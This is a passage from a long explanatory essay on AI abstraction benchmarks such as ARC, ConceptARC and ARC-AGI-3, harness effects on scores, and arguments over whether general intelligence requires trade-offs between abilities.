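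Beger and colleagues tested another model, GPT-5.2, by replacing each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&". The rules stayed the same, but its average score on the public puzzles fell from 79% to 65% on the first version of ARC and from 23% to 15% on the second. They take this as a sign that the model had adapted too closely to the digits. Rows of punctuation marks may also be harder for a model to read, and swapping the digits for one another would show how much that matters. The model still solved about four fifths as many puzzles of the first version as before, a much smaller loss than Lewis and Mitchell saw with altered alphabets.

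### Right answers by the wrong rule

Beger and colleagues also asked whether models that solve such puzzles find the rule the puzzle's author intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler problems, each based on one idea, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They had three models from 2025 solve each problem and state the rule in words, then compared the answers and rules with people's. Given the grids as digits, o3 got 77% correct, compared with 73% for people.

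In one problem, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from each grid, and a person wrote exactly that rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and deleting the first two. This happened to fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the test grid. In another problem, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest colours and chose the one with the second-lowest number. Both rules give 4 for the row 1, 4, 8, but for the row 4, 8, 1 the intended rule gives 8 and Claude's still gives 4.

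o3 gave an unintended or plainly wrong rule for about 27% of its correct answers, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. People mostly wrote about objects and shapes, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values. However, Beger and colleagues could not classify about a fifth of the human rules. The people also saw coloured pictures, which gave them no reason to compare colours by number. They might have found some of the same shortcuts if they had seen rows of digits, but nobody has tested this.

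The models' stated rules are a good guide to what the models did. In more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the answer matched the stated rule, whether or not the answer was right. But a model's stated rule, like a person's stated reason, may not be what produced the answer.

Scores could also understate the models' abilities. When o3 received the puzzles as images and could run code, it produced the intended rule for 40% of them but the correct grid for only 29%. In some cases it produced the right rule but got the size of the grid wrong or put a cell in the wrong place.

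### Using the same rule again

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to use it in more than one way. In the puzzle with grey cells, a person who can colour the rows can also work backwards and infer that a green row came from a grey cell on the right. Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five such uses on 400 puzzles from the first version of ARC. The model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids obeyed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and recover an input from its output.

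The scores of the five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 25 to 52 percentage points when they had to pass all five tests instead of just producing the usual answer. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. These figures make the models look worse than they are, partly because a solver that passes each test 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and nobody has reported how people do on the five tests. It is more telling that models often contradicted their own rule even after writing it correctly as a program.

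In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could apply one rule to ten different grids. They built 1,600 new puzzles from interchangeable parts: a scene, a way of selecting objects in it and something to do to them. One puzzle might show a hollow rectangle with dots around and inside it, and require the solver to turn the dots inside green. Selecting the dots above the rectangle instead would make a new puzzle. The set therefore tests new combinations, although the models may have seen similar puzzles before.

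The best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It was right 83% of the time on puzzles about the centre of a grid, but only 36% on puzzles about "same" and "different", the relation that crows and baboons had to match. These puzzles require much more than matching, so the figures do not show that crows are better than the model at abstraction.

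The results apply only to models whose weights anyone can download, and stronger models might be more consistent. Three examples per puzzle may also be too few for a machine. When the researchers trained a small network from scratch on 24 examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten grids for 58% of the puzzles. They did not test people, who might also slip up on some of the ten grids.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for abstractions inside Qwen. They recorded its internal activity after it had read the examples, then compared the activity for puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving, with the activity for puzzles that called for different ones. A puzzle with the same operation produced the more similar activity 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure barely changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So Qwen seems to represent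 "recolour" or "move" as something different puzzles share, though Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that it uses this to find its answers.

### A game without instructions

In the first two versions of ARC, the solver receives all the evidence at once. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games, and the player has to gather the evidence by playing. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each action, so quick reflexes do not help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the player is not told what the keys do or how to win.

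In one game, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to recreate a small picture shown in the corner. A newcomer must discover what each key does, guess that the picture is the goal and plan the moves. The first level is easy, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Except for some opening levels, the designers rejected any level that random key presses would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

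The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for every game they finished. Ten people tried each game, once each. The foundation considered including a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, although many individual attempts failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. OpenAI would benefit from a low human figure, but it based the estimate on the foundation's records.

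### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, and thinking between actions costs nothing. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it and takes the one in the middle as the baseline. If *h* is the number of actions that person used and *a* is the number the model used, the model's score for the level is

(h ÷ a)²

Suppose five people complete a level in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions, and the baseline is 20. Dividing the baseline by the model's number of actions and squaring the result gives a score of 100% for 20 actions, 64% for 25 and 25% for 40. Squaring further lowers the score of a model that tries everything until something works. The test ends if the model has not finished after 100 actions, five times the baseline.

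A model that beats the baseline on a level can score more than 100% for it. The text of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper limits this score to 115%, but its printed formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total, and a model's score for the game cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels it has completed. A model that plays the first three levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores 6 ÷ 15, or 40%.

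The rules were stricter at launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the second-best of the ten players set the baseline, and beating it earned nothing extra. In the example above, the baseline would have been 17 actions, and the model that took 40 would have scored 18% instead of 25%.

### From half a percent to 62.7%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the next releases did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games to find out why. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth action that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to make the picture. GPT-5.5 kept mistaking unfamiliar games for ones it knew, such as Tetris or Frogger.

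Opus 4.7 also finished the first level of one game, in 37 actions, using the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered from the mistake. A person might make the same mistake, but would probably start to doubt the rule once it stopped working.

Scores then rose quickly. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions OpenAI designed, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. All these results come from 55 unpublished games.

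Both of Astra's scores are above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, which was for easier games. In December, Faisal reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with OpenAI's arrangement. The year's contest required entrants to publish their programs and run them without an internet connection, and the winner scored 72.56%.

### What the harness lets a model remember

The two conditions for Astra differ in the harness, the software around the model. A current model writes out private reasoning before it acts. Under the standard harness, that reasoning disappears after every action, and the model keeps only the notes in its visible reply. OpenAI's harness saves the private reasoning from one action to the next. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction.

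OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and, once the record passed 175,000 characters, its oldest moves, so the model had to keep working out the same game. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

For Astra, memory mattered far more than the amount of reasoning it did before each move:

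| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning reasons in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The fair comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, because both models used the standard harness. Many news stories compared 99.9% with 7.8%, including one by the technology site TNW, which later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's 99.9% seems fairer for a comparison with people. The people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and they would surely have done worse with only a few notes to themselves.

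ARC Prize now publishes both figures, but it says a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It is concerned that a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University studied three of the games and then built a harness. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one of the other public games, but the model still scored zero on another. OpenAI's harness is less open to this objection, because it only preserves and summarises what the model has worked out, and developers can use it for any task. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without a harness from Nvidia and completed every level with it, so Astra's rivals may also have been weaker at remembering than at reasoning.

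### What Astra did, and what it cost

Astra's notes show that it reduced each game to a compact symbolic description of where the objects were, what affected what and which actions to take next. It wrote these descriptions in a shorthand it had invented. In a game with adjustable coloured bars, for instance, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" meant that it would lengthen one bar and then shorten another. When researchers let it run code, it built a small set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added one for fighting and one for predicting the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

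This is abstraction in the sense of finding a rule and using it, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do a few months earlier. It also resembles Dehaene's proposal that people store patterns as short programs made of symbols. But Astra's notes, like the rules in Beger's study, need checking against what it did. Its success on the later levels is good evidence that most of the notes were right.

Using OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. The comparison favours Astra in one respect, because the testers were paid for finishing games and so had a reason to play fast but little reason to save key presses, while a model can spend a long time on each action without losing points.

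The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The score also doesn't count what Astra learned before the test, which Chollet's definition would include. People who take the test have played some games too, but perhaps not as many as Astra had seen in training. The foundation tried to limit this advantage by making the hidden games unlike both the public ones and existing video games.

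When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It accepts that Astra passed the test and calls this a major advance, but does not call Astra AGI, because the games are a narrow sample of what people can learn. Unlike much of real life, each game has fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance. In September the foundation was considering how the next version might test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

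### Compression as a test of abstraction

In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, criticises ARC for testing whether a system behaves like a human, which he says is not the same as being intelligent. He and his colleagues published a test that does not use people as its standard. It is based on compression, which means replacing data with a shorter description from which the data can be rebuilt. He regards science as compression too, since a law of planetary motion replaces a long list of observed positions.

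In the test, a model must continue a sequence or find a rule that generates it. Suppose the sequence is 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on for a thousand terms. A program that lists every term is correct but compresses nothing. The program "square each whole number from 1 to 1,000" is far shorter, and its rule also predicts the next term. If the sequence is random, no shorter program exists, and a good solver should not claim to have found one.

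Zenil reports that some newer language models did worse on this test than the versions they replaced. He suspects developers are tuning them for tests based on human abilities. That would fit the evidence of heavy practice on the first two versions of ARC, but other changes between versions could have the same effect. For example, developers may have trained a model to prefer a safe answer, and printing the sequence is always safe.

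Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Zenil's test depends on a quantity that no program can compute exactly, so his team must approximate it. He also sets the standard at flawless abstraction and prediction, which he does not expect people to reach. A model's low score against that ideal therefore does not show that people generalise better. Testing that would require giving people the same sequences. Zenil says the results moved him closer to researchers who think that pattern matching and more data can lead to general intelligence, though he still thinks today's models can do only very basic abstract reasoning.

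### How to look behind a score

Mitchell, who worked on several of these studies, argues that researchers still lack good methods for finding out how machines solve problems. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes her view that AI is an "alien intelligence", which psychologists should study with the methods they use for babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse stopped tapping when the questioner's head moved slightly, and that he failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

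In March 2026, Mitchell said that dealing with novelty takes analogy and something like a model of the world, and that she did not think language models had this ability yet (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). Astra's play six months later is evidence against her view, at least for small worlds with fixed rules. It kept a working model of each game, updated it and used it to plan. Her point about method still holds, because no one could have learned this from the score alone. The same kind of records showed that Opus 4.7 had won a level while relying on a false theory.

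Pfungst's method would also work on Astra. An experimenter could wait until Astra had mastered a game and then change one rule, for example by making the key that used to lengthen a bar move it sideways. If Astra relies on a model of how the game works, it should notice the first failed prediction, correct that one entry in its notes and keep the rest. A system that had learned only which actions usually lead to success would have to start again. People could take the same test, and comparing how many actions each player needed to recover would show how similarly people and Astra learn.

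## Must a mind that is strong in one ability be weaker in another?

A machine that learns new games in fewer moves than people do may still be worse than people at something else. Some writers think it must be, because any mind that is stronger in some abilities has to be weaker in others, so no single machine could outdo people at everything. They mostly mean the skills a mind already has, although the mathematical theorem they cite is about the ability to learn.

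### The trade-off argument

Kevin Kelly argues in a 2017 essay on The Technium that a mind strong in one ability must be weaker in another. Engineers, he writes, cannot optimise every feature of a design at once: "You can only have tradeoffs." A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly compares AI to the machines of the industrial revolution. For any physical feat, such as running or lifting, some machine beats the average person, but no single machine beats that person at everything.

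The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the idea in an essay, also from 2017, that he later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He asks us to imagine an organism that is fitter than every existing species in that species' own habitat. It would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can describe such a creature, but evolution cannot produce it, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a superintelligent mind. He also expects specialists to outcompete any mind that does fairly well at everything.

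Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more tasks. They doubt that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry could match a specialist at either task.

Kelly's version of the argument has three steps:

1. No design is best at every task.
2. A machine that is unusually good at some tasks must therefore be worse at others.
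3. So no single machine will be better than people at everything people do.

Goldfeder and colleagues take a more moderate position than Kelly. They want AI that can adapt to outdo people at any task people can do, but they expect it to need many specialised parts.

The argument has a gap, because "worse at others" could mean worse than a specialist or worse than a person. A mind could be worse than a specialist at each ability and still better than a person at all of them. The computer scientist Edward Felten makes this objection to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. Intelligence could likewise consist of many abilities, with one mind better than another at every one.

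Kelly's conclusion therefore needs another premise, that people are already close to the best a mind can be. He asks why we couldn't be at the maximum but gives no evidence that we are, and at the end of the essay he says he could be wrong.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel, like Goldfeder and colleagues, cites a mathematical result to support the claim that no design is best at everything. In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved several no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning or search method beats another if we average their results evenly over all possible problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that anyone can check by counting.

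Suppose there are three kinds of berry, each either safe or poisonous. Two learners find out which of the first two are safe and have to guess about the third. One always guesses that the third is like the second, and the other always guesses the opposite.

| First two berries | Third berry could be | Guess "same as the second" | Guess "opposite of the second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | Safe or poisonous | Safe: right in 1 case of 2 | Poisonous: right in 1 case of 2 |
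| Safe, poisonous | Safe or poisonous | Poisonous: right in 1 case of 2 | Safe: right in 1 case of 2 |
| Poisonous, safe | Safe or poisonous | Safe: right in 1 case of 2 | Poisonous: right in 1 case of 2 |
| Poisonous, poisonous | Safe or poisonous | Poisonous: right in 1 case of 2 | Safe: right in 1 case of 2 |

There are eight ways to label the three berries, and each learner guesses the third berry correctly in four of them. Any other way of guessing would do equally well, because two labellings always fit what the learner has seen, and the third berry is safe in one and poisonous in the other.

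The same count works for larger problems. If there are *n* inputs and *k* possible labels, and the learner has seen *m* of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit what it has seen. Each possible label for the next unseen input appears in kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these labellings, so any guess is right in one out of every *k* of them.

Researchers often choose between learning methods by holding back some of their data and picking the method that predicts it best. Averaged over all possible problems, picking the method that predicts it worst would work just as well (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

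The theorem cannot support Kelly's conclusion on its own, because it applies to every pair of learners. It also implies that, averaged over all possible problems, people learn no better than goldfish. But people learn far more than goldfish about the problems that either ever meets, and a machine could be ahead of people in the same way.

A similar result holds for agents that act in the world. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. This is because for any agent, including a person, one can invent an environment that rewards exactly what that agent would do and punishes everything else. So no machine could beat a particular person in every conceivable environment. But people who worry about superhuman AI, or hope for it, don't have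 such environments in mind.

### Why real problems are easier

The no free lunch theorem gives every possible labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings are patternless. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems do have patterns, which they looked for by trying to compress the labels. A random string of yes/no labels has at most a 1 in 524,288 chance of having a description 20 bits shorter than itself. They compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried, including collections of photographs, which would be very unlikely if the labels were random.

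Researchers have found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned to make useful predictions, although the images looked like nothing in nature. Even untrained language models, with random weights, gave higher probability to simple continuations of a number sequence. If most real problems have simple patterns, a single learner that favours such patterns can do well in many fields.

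Wolpert, who never claimed that real problems are evenly spread, replies that their unevenness does not by itself tell us which method suits them. To choose a method, we have to assume something about the world that the data cannot prove. Ebtekar and colleagues show that past success doesn't remove this difficulty, because the next problem could still be of any kind. This is Hume's problem of whether the future will resemble the past.

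Evolution faces the same difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a huge population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to every situation. Each day brings a new situation, and only creatures with the right response survive. If the original responses were completely random, the survivors of the first three days would do no better than chance on the fourth. They do better only if the population started with a bias. Real populations have such a bias because simple chemical machinery produces simple responses more often than complicated ones.

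People depend on an inductive bias, a set of unproven assumptions, as much as machines do. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) notes that many standard methods are generic and need a person to supply the assumptions for each use. The theorems show that every learner needs some assumptions, but a learner can use different ones for different problems.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

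In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. One of them, Yann LeCun, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. As an example, he said people are terrible at chess compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore the possible moves.

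Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

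Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues replied in a paper two months later. They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that even if brains were, people with limited time and memory could handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

They are clearly right that people can learn only a sliver of all possible rules. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 40 yes/no facts has to cover about 1.1 trillion combinations. Most such rules have no pattern, so a person would have to learn each answer separately. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, that would take about 3,500 years. But hardly anyone would ever need to learn a rule like that.

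Hassabis's standard has the opposite problem. It cannot show that one mind is more general than another, because even a desktop computer from the 1980s could compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that any claim to learn in general assumes some range of tasks. If we name a range, such as everything people do for work or pleasure, we can compare how much of it different minds cover, and people cover far more than chess engines do.

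LeCun's evidence that people play chess far below the best possible level also counts against the premise that Kelly's argument needs. If people play badly because they have too little memory, a machine with more memory can play better without giving up anything that people do well.

### Logic, resources and biology

Some trade-offs are a matter of logic. A doctor who has to judge blurred scans can report every doubtful shadow and alarm many healthy patients, or report only the clear ones and miss some tumours. With the same scans and the same skill, neither a doctor nor a machine, however large, can reduce both kinds of error. But sharper scans or greater skill reduce both, so this trade-off doesn't prevent one doctor or machine from being better than another in every way.

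Other trade-offs come from limited resources. Suppose performance at a task depends only on the resources a system devotes to it. A specialist with 100 units can use them all on one task, while a generalist with 100 units and 100 tasks has only one unit for each. A generalist with 10,000 units can use 100 on every task and match a 100-unit specialist at each. A specialist with 10,000 units would do better still at its one task, but people can't increase their resources that much. A machine that developers can enlarge may do worse than an equally large specialist at that specialist's task and still outperform people at every task.

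In practice, learning one task also affects how well a system does others. A system that has learned to read French needs less practice to learn to read Spanish. Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise the opposite case, negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a network worse at another. Developers can reduce this by making a model use different groups of weights for different inputs. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation, and they concede that a general system with such internal specialists might match a protein-folding specialist. This greatly weakens their case against a single general system. The brain also has specialised regions, and we still say that one person can both sing and do arithmetic.

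A language model that can run other programs also doesn't have to do everything with its own weights. Hoel doubts that any one brain or network could play perfect Go, spot two matching pixels on a noisy screen, tell a funny story and bluff at poker. But such a model can start a Go engine, or write a few lines of code to compare the pixels. People have used tools to escape many of their biological limits too, for example by hunting whales without learning to swim like orcas.

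Hoel also cites tests in which no simple program played a wide range of video games well. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, although it trained a separate network for each game. GPT-6 Astra has since played dozens of unfamiliar games with a single set of weights. In a note at the end of his essay, Hoel accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks without switching between separate modules. He expects to see AI with general abilities equal to a human's, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

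Making models larger and giving them tools does not remove every trade-off. A larger model usually costs more per answer and may take longer. Choosing the right tool and judging its result also take skill. More chips cannot make up for data that nobody has collected, such as thousands of scans of a disease that only 50 people have ever had.

The third source of trade-offs is the history of biological brains, which the blogger Kaura emphasises in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel. Many of the limits on human brains, such as noisy cells and the need for food, do not apply to computers. Evolution also selected brains for leaving descendants rather than for solving problems. In a group, being likeable and letting cleverer companions do the thinking can be an advantage, so people may have social biases that make them worse at reasoning.

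Kaura adds that a machine could make many trade-offs temporary. If better memory interferes with creativity, a machine could have separate settings or modules for the two and use whichever suited the job, whereas a person can't temporarily switch off some of their memory. Kaura accepts that machines will eventually face trade-offs, but sees no reason why these should begin at the human level.

### Did people give up memory for language?

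The best-known evidence for trade-offs between species comes from chimpanzees. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported a memory test at Kyoto University. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and after a fraction of a second white squares covered them. The participant then had to touch the squares in the order of the numbers underneath. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% of the trials right, while university students got about 40%.

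Matsuzawa proposed that our ancestors once had this kind of memory, which chimpanzees kept, but lost it as they evolved language, our most distinctive ability, because the brain had no room for both.

But Ayumu had practised extensively and the students hadn't. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and they became as accurate as Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) then trained two students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. The studies were tiny, but two trained people are enough to show that human brains can do the task. Ayumu's performance therefore gives no reason to think that people lost anything.

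Even a real difference in memory between chimpanzees and people would not have shown that language caused it, since the two species differ in many other ways. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on tests of short-term memory, whereas one might expect them to do worse if language used up capacity that memory needed.

Better evidence comes from London taxi drivers, who have to memorise about 25,000 streets. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues (2006) compared them with bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers knew more about how London's landmarks relate to one another, but they were worse at learning some kinds of new visual information. They also had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. This looks like a real trade-off, probably because space in the hippocampus is limited. An engineer can give a satnav more storage, so adding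 a map of Paris doesn't require deleting the map of London.

### Why aren't people smarter already?

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that if a small change to the brain would make us cleverer without drawbacks, it should already have evolved. They therefore expect most simple enhancements to have drawbacks.

Stimulant drugs often help people who have trouble concentrating, but can make people who already concentrate well perform worse. People with too little focus are easily distracted, while focusing too hard makes them miss what is going on elsewhere. Memory can also be too strong, as when someone with post-traumatic stress disorder cannot stop reliving a terrible event.

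This is a good reason to be sceptical of pills that promise to make everyone a genius, but it applies less to machines. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2009) listed cases in which an improvement might have few drawbacks even though evolution had not made it. Conditions may have changed, so that a brain that needs more food is no longer much of a danger to its owner. People may want something evolution did not select for, such as a talent for algebra. Or there may be no series of small, useful steps that leads to the better design. All three exceptions apply to machines, because engineers can design them from scratch.

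The stimulant example also mixes up how a person divides attention with how much attention they have. Every driver has to divide attention between the road ahead and the side streets, and can concentrate too hard on either. But a driver with more attention could watch both better.

### Exploring and exploiting

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks a trade-off between exploring and exploiting helps explain why humans have such a long childhood. Exploring means trying something that may work less well, in order to learn, and exploiting means using what one already knows to get a good result. She has argued that abilities like these trade off against each other, so there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines.

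Suppose a restaurant you know serves a good meal 60% of the time. A new one has opened, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. On your last night in town, the place you know is the better choice, because the new one has an average chance of only 50%. If you are staying for years, it is worth trying the new one often enough to find out how good it is. You can then go to whichever is better, which on average gives you a good meal about 68% of the time.

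Children have years to use what they learn by exploring, and their parents bear many of the consequences of their mistakes. Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues (2014) showed four- and five-year-olds and university students a machine that lit up when certain blocks were on it. In one condition, it needed two blocks at once. The children were more likely than the students to apply this rule to new blocks, while the students tended to assume that a single block was enough. The students' assumption is sensible, since many everyday causes work alone, but it made them slower to notice an exception.

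The restaurant example is partly a logical trade-off, because one person can't go to both restaurants on the same night. A machine can ease the trade-off because its operator can run many copies. One copy in a thousand might try unusual methods while the rest use the best method so far, and the operator can then share that copy's discoveries with the others. Where a mistake could kill someone, as in choosing drug doses, even one copy experimenting carelessly is too many. The same is true of human doctors, so this limit gives people no advantage over machines.

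### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. LeCun made the same point in 2025 when he said that robots still couldn't do what any cat can do.

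Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at both that people hardly notice the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people are worse at it and find it hard. Goldfeder and colleagues use the paradox as evidence that human abilities reflect what our ancestors needed to survive.

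Moravec's paradox shows that people and computers have different strengths, but not that strength in one area causes weakness in another. Deep Blue could not walk, but nobody thinks it would have played worse chess if IBM had attached it to a robot that could. Moravec thought robots lagged because computers were not yet powerful enough, and he expected them to catch up.

Another likely cause is a lack of data. The internet holds an enormous amount of text but almost no record of how much pressure a hand uses to pick up an egg. If that is the main cause, robots should be able to improve as companies collect such records, without getting worse at language.

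### Abilities that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. If strengths generally came at the expense of other strengths, we would expect the opposite. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores.

Some animals show a similar pattern. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, which included finding their way through water and telling smells apart. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed such studies in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017) and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was fairly good in rodents and primates.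 But when Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) analysed how individual chimpanzees differed on their set of physical and social tasks, they found no single general factor.

These correlations do not rule out trade-offs. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained why with an example about money. A pound spent on a house cannot also be spent on a car, so every family faces a trade-off between them. Yet families with expensive houses often have expensive cars, because some families are much richer than others. If one family has £100,000 and spends 60% of it on a house, it has £60,000 for the house and £40,000 for a car. A family with £300,000 that spends only 40% on a house has £120,000 for the house and £180,000 for a car, so it can buy a more expensive house with a smaller share of its money.

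Minds could work the same way. Perhaps every brain has to divide its resources, but some brains have more to divide because of their genes, health or schooling. Then Hoel could be right that trade-offs exist, and Felten could also be right that one mind can be better than another at everything.

### The same pattern in AI models

AI models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and this pattern is even stronger than in people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between those in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks.

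Not every analysis finds just one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors, which its researchers called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But these were positively correlated too, so models that were better at one tended to be better at the others.

The figures exaggerate how closely abilities are linked. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the models come from different years, because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose two old models score 30 and 40 on a writing test, and 40 and 30 on a mathematics test. Two new models score 80 and 90 on writing, and 90 and 80 on mathematics. Within each pair, the model that is better at writing is worse at mathematics, but across all four models the correlation between the two tests is 0.92.

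Real models show some signs of such hidden differences. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large factor and a much smaller one that could almost be chance. Models that scored high on the small factor were relatively good at tasks that require many steps of independent action but relatively bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. "Claudiness" is a joking reference to Anthropic's Claude models.

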